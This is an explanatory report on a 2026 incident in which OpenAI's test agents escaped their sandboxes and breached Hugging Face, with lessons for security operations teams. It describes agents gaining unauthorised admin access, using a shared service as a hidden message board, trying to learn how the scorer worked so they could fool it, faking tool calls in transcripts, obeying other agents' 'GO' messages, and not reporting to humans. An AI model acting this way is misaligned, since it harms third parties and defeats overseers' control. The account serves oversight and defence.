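In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. No outside attacker was manipulating them, and nobody had asked them to access the site. OpenAI had tried to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but some of its staff had seen both limits fail about six weeks earlier.

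Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's *Incident Technical Report* covers events from the first odd behaviour in spring to the clean-up. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) focuses on how the agents reasoned and worked together between 7 and 13 July. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days.

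### What the agents had been asked to do

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether an agent can turn a software vulnerability into a working attack. In each task, the agent must break into a test program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. According to METR, agents were instructed to use only the vulnerability named in the task and warned that any other approach would fail.

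Some of the tasks were probably impossible. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another were among those 198. OpenAI also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow, and the longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to start probing its surroundings.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells to customers, with its safeguards reduced. Training had sometimes rewarded the research model for cheating. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to where the original was stored, copied it and earned a reward. OpenAI found that such cheating became more common as training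 went on.

### The limits that should have held

Each agent worked in its own sandbox without direct internet access. OpenAI's outbound network controls were supposed to block any attempt to get out, and agents on different tasks weren't supposed to communicate. The agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use an internal service that fetched packages from the internet.

That service undermined both limits. It could reach the internet, and the agents got it to fetch things other than packages. They also shared one login to it, so they could leave messages there for one another. As with the phishing agent and the ticketing system, the harm came through access that the agents needed for their work.

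Several other safeguards weren't running. OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop its products from carrying out cyberattacks, to measure what the models could do without them. The evaluation also lacked the second model that reviews risky actions and the production instructions to stay within bounds. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of many of its internal coding agents, but not of the agents in these tests.

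### Six weeks of warnings

The message board began on 12 May, during a training run, when an agent that couldn't reach a file it needed left a note in the package service asking whether another agent had it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. On 26 May, agents used the service to reach the internet, which was forbidden. Around that time, an internal team at OpenAI noticed both the messages and the internet access.

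On 26 June, agents gave themselves administrator rights over the package service. A security monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. On-call staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the service as a message board, but advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

The agents then put so much load on the service that it failed on 4 July. This time responders found the unauthorised administrator account, took the service offline and rebuilt it without the shared login. The rebuild also happened to erase the messages. But the leaders of the response didn't know how important the message board was, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents were back on the internet, and by that evening they had a new message board.

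The decision on 27 June to let the run continue is the most instructive of these failures, because detection worked and staff correctly identified the source. OpenAI doesn't explain the decision. One plausible reason is that agents in a hacking test are supposed to do things that look like attacks, so an alarming signal had an innocent explanation. An analyst could make the same mistake with the phishing agent, since its job includes unusual searches and sudden account changes.

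Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed warnings and failed to act on them. Security practitioners quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) say the company's account leaves open which standards and controls the industry should adopt. OpenAI concedes that some early signals should have led to an earlier response.

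### The breach, and who noticed

About 1,200 agents used the new message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. On 10 July, one of them found and shared working Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed online. Early on 11 July, agents got a Hugging Face server to disclose confidential data. That afternoon they ran their first command on one of the company's production servers, and in under 13 hours they had administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

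About 700 agents took part. They ran code on 41 production servers, copied four private code repositories and collected credentials for databases, cloud accounts and the company's internal messaging system. In updates to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents also used four accounts on four other services.

Hugging Face's own security team and agents detected the intrusion and shut it out on 13 July. The company announced the incident on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data.

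OpenAI's next useful alert came at 12:03 on 19 July, when its monitoring tool flagged unusual use of logins connected to the package service. By then the agents were attacking OpenAI's own research systems. In the five and a half hours before responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors, and gained administrator control of a research cluster. Out-of-band monitoring is meant to keep sensor credentials out of agents' reach.

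OpenAI discovered its involvement on 20 July. Its responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

Stopping the agents completely took longer. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July, OpenAI had reports that every job using that family of models had stopped, but it found another job running and shut it down on 29 July. Agents based on a different internal model also regained administrator access on 19 July with keys that earlier agents had left behind. A SOC that revokes an agent's credentials should therefore also look for accounts, keys and notes that the agent created.

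### Why hundreds of agents joined in

The agents had little to gain from the attack. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the benchmark's research paper and believed that the scorer would also check how they got the flag. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this check worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the calculated flags.

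METR examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. In their reasoning, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. METR estimates that the scorer was the main motive for about 60% of the agents and the solutions for about 30%, but an AI model made these classifications and METR didn't have time to check them closely.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but few refused to join. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. One reasoned that the attack was out of scope but that its task was impossible and its peers were already attacking. METR's search found between three and six agents that considered telling a person, but none did. Some thought reporting it wasn't their job, and others saw no easy way to do so.

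Agents also treated messages from other agents as permission. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that stopped before running code on Hugging Face's systems because the user hadn't asked for that. Another agent, which had no authority to grant permission, then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent continued, reasoning, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!"

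METR counted 429 cryptographically signed messages and 19 agents that had published keys. The signatures could show which agent had sent an instruction, but no person had authorized any of those agents to issue it. The delegation schemes described earlier separate identity from authority for the same reason.

The agents respected some limits. When one proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed it as social engineering, and the first agent complied. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the incident, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This restraint probably reduced the damage, but controls were still needed because the same agents continued to use stolen credentials.

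### Where OpenAI and METR differ

The two accounts agree on the sequence of events but differ on several points that matter for oversight.

| Question | OpenAI | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the agents attack Hugging Face? | The technical report says they wanted to find solutions online | Mostly to learn how the scorer worked |
| Did agents alter records of their actions? | No attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see | About 7% of the transcripts contain faked tool calls, all apparently small tests |
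| How unusual was this? | A rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from peers | Whether it was part of a wider pattern was outside the investigation |

OpenAI's shorter summary comes closer to METR's view of the agents' motive. According to the summary, agents kept attacking Hugging Face because of what they believed about the grader, even though many already had the right flag. The motive affects the remedy, because keeping answers away from agents would stop one that is looking for solutions but not one that is trying to find out how its overseers will judge it.

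The disagreement about records matters more for auditing. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which an agent appeared to run one command while something else happened, and says these changes appear in the transcripts OpenAI supplied. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors use a separate log. The fakes METR noticed were obvious, but it can't rule out subtler ones. A SOC therefore shouldn't trust a trace just because the harness recorded it, particularly if the agent may have escaped its sandbox.

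METR's investigation was only partly independent. OpenAI set the dates, agreed on the seven questions with METR and could remove non-public information. METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing apart from the redactions it points out. It took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. Because the transcripts were so long, METR relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, to read them. Those agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing. METR didn't check the claims in OpenAI's report or assess its safeguards.

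Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI hasn't published the exact prompt. OpenAI also withheld details of the agents' computing budgets and of how it trained the research model. The damage might have been worse if many of the agents, including the main coordinators, hadn't stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and nobody has explained why they did.

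### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now runs high-risk agents in virtual-machine sandboxes, with separate network controls around the sandbox and around the wider group of computers. It is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that agents share. It has also added decoys, and automated tests that try to break its controls, because a limit that works today may fail after an unrelated change.

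OpenAI now also monitors the reasoning and actions of agents in all tool-using training and evaluation runs with models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something worrying. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. On 27 June, by contrast, the staff on call apparently needed a reason to stop the run.

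A one-hour response would have been fast enough at Hugging Face, where more than 11 hours passed between the first leak of confidential data and the first command on a server. It would be far too slow for the phishing agent, which could disable 720 accounts in an hour at a rate of one every five seconds. A SOC can copy the rule of stopping when in doubt, but it also needs automatic limits for actions that take seconds.

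OpenAI is also training its models to report impossible tasks and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. It paused some training while it made these changes, and its largest planned training run was still on hold when it published its findings on 26 August.

OpenAI offers evidence that better safeguards would have helped. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that agents attacked infrastructure over 100 times less often when they ran with the harness and instructions from its commercial products. Both results are encouraging, but they come from OpenAI's own tests after the breach. The company had improved its monitoring with knowledge of this incident, so the test is weak evidence of how well it would catch a different one. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate, and staff who receive hundreds of false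 alarms might again let a run continue.

Outsiders haven't verified that the changes address the cause. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine whether particular training runs produced such behaviour and whether a developer's remedies would reliably fix it. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months.

### Other incidents and tests

Anthropic's agents, like OpenAI's, reached real systems. On 30 July, the company disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests dating back to April. One model published a harmful software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic later halted its external cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

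In June, another OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The incident became public in September. Reading a file does less visible damage than taking over a server, but nobody can undo the disclosure.

The table separates OpenAI's July breach into stages, because different people detected them.

| Incident | Control expected to prevent it | How it was detected | Delay | Remedy |
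|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents reach one another and the internet, May | Separate sandboxes and network limits | An internal team saw it | Leaders still hadn't grasped its importance on 5 July, nearly six weeks later | New rules on escalation, after the breach |
| OpenAI agents take over the package service, 26 June | Restricted permissions | A security alert the next day, then an outage | Nine days until responders found the takeover | Service rebuilt without the shared login |
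| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Sandboxes, network limits and Hugging Face's own defences | Hugging Face detected it | Nine days until OpenAI linked it to its agents | Test stopped, research model withdrawn, stronger isolation |
| OpenAI agents take over a research cluster, 19 July | Sandboxes and restricted permissions | A security alert | Five and a half hours from alert to first shutdown | Cluster rebuilt, faster shutdown tools planned |
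| Anthropic models breach three organisations, from April | A correctly configured test environment | Unclear | Public three to four months after the earliest tests | Cyber evaluations halted, some training paused |
| OpenAI agent opens Medicare files, June | Limits on access to non-public files | Unclear | Public about three months later | Unclear |

These incidents show that agents can exceed their scope, but not how often they do. In August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, reported 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet during cyber tests with safeguards off. They occurred in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. If the runs were independent, this result is consistent with a true rate of roughly 4% to 14% under those conditions.

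The institute's September test, run entirely in simulation, measured how often agents completed a software supply-chain attack that nobody had requested and whose targets were out of scope. With OpenAI's cyber filters off, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. The newer model did worse, even though it came after the Hugging Face breach. But the test counts completed attacks, so part of the increase may come from greater skill, since a weaker model might attempt as many attacks and fail more often.

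### Does this apply to a SOC?

There are good reasons not to apply these rates to security agents. Most of the evidence comes from tests of hacking ability or from training runs, where the models had been told to attack something and had their safeguards removed. The Hugging Face breach also involved tens of thousands of agents, impossible tasks and a research model trained to keep going. The phishing agent, by contrast, investigates one ticket for a few minutes, and its task usually has an answer. If OpenAI's 100-fold reduction holds up in ordinary use, a commercial agent in its normal harness should be much less likely to behave this way.

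However, the organisations affected were real, and OpenAI has far more security staff and knowledge of its own models than most companies that will buy a SOC agent. The weaknesses were also ordinary ones, such as a shared login, a trusted service with too much access, and a warning that never reached the people making decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part. A SOC agent may not need to break out of anything, because it already has permission to disable accounts and isolate laptops.

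The first reading is more convincing about frequency, since nobody can estimate from these cases how often a phishing agent will exceed its scope. But a SOC can recognise several of the same conditions in its own systems, which makes the second reading more convincing about oversight.

One is a task the agent can't complete, such as establishing who signed in when the login records for the hour of the phishing email are missing. The agent needs an acceptable way to report this, like the "uncertain" verdict available to the university SOC's agent. If a manager counts every "uncertain" as a failure, the SOC has a reason to choose or tune agents that find an answer by any available means.

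Agents can also end up passing messages to each other through shared tickets and memories, even if nobody intended it. One agent might write "approved, disable the account" in a ticket, and another might treat this as permission. The checking service should accept an approval only from an authenticated person or an agent to which someone has delegated that decision.

The SOC also has to decide in advance who may stop an agent. In OpenAI's case, one team knew about the messages in May, the staff on call saw them in June, and the leaders responding in July didn't understand their importance. In a smaller company, the night-shift analyst may be the only person who sees the phishing agent using another agent's login. That analyst needs the authority to stop the agent at once, even if its behaviour might be part of a legitimate investigation.
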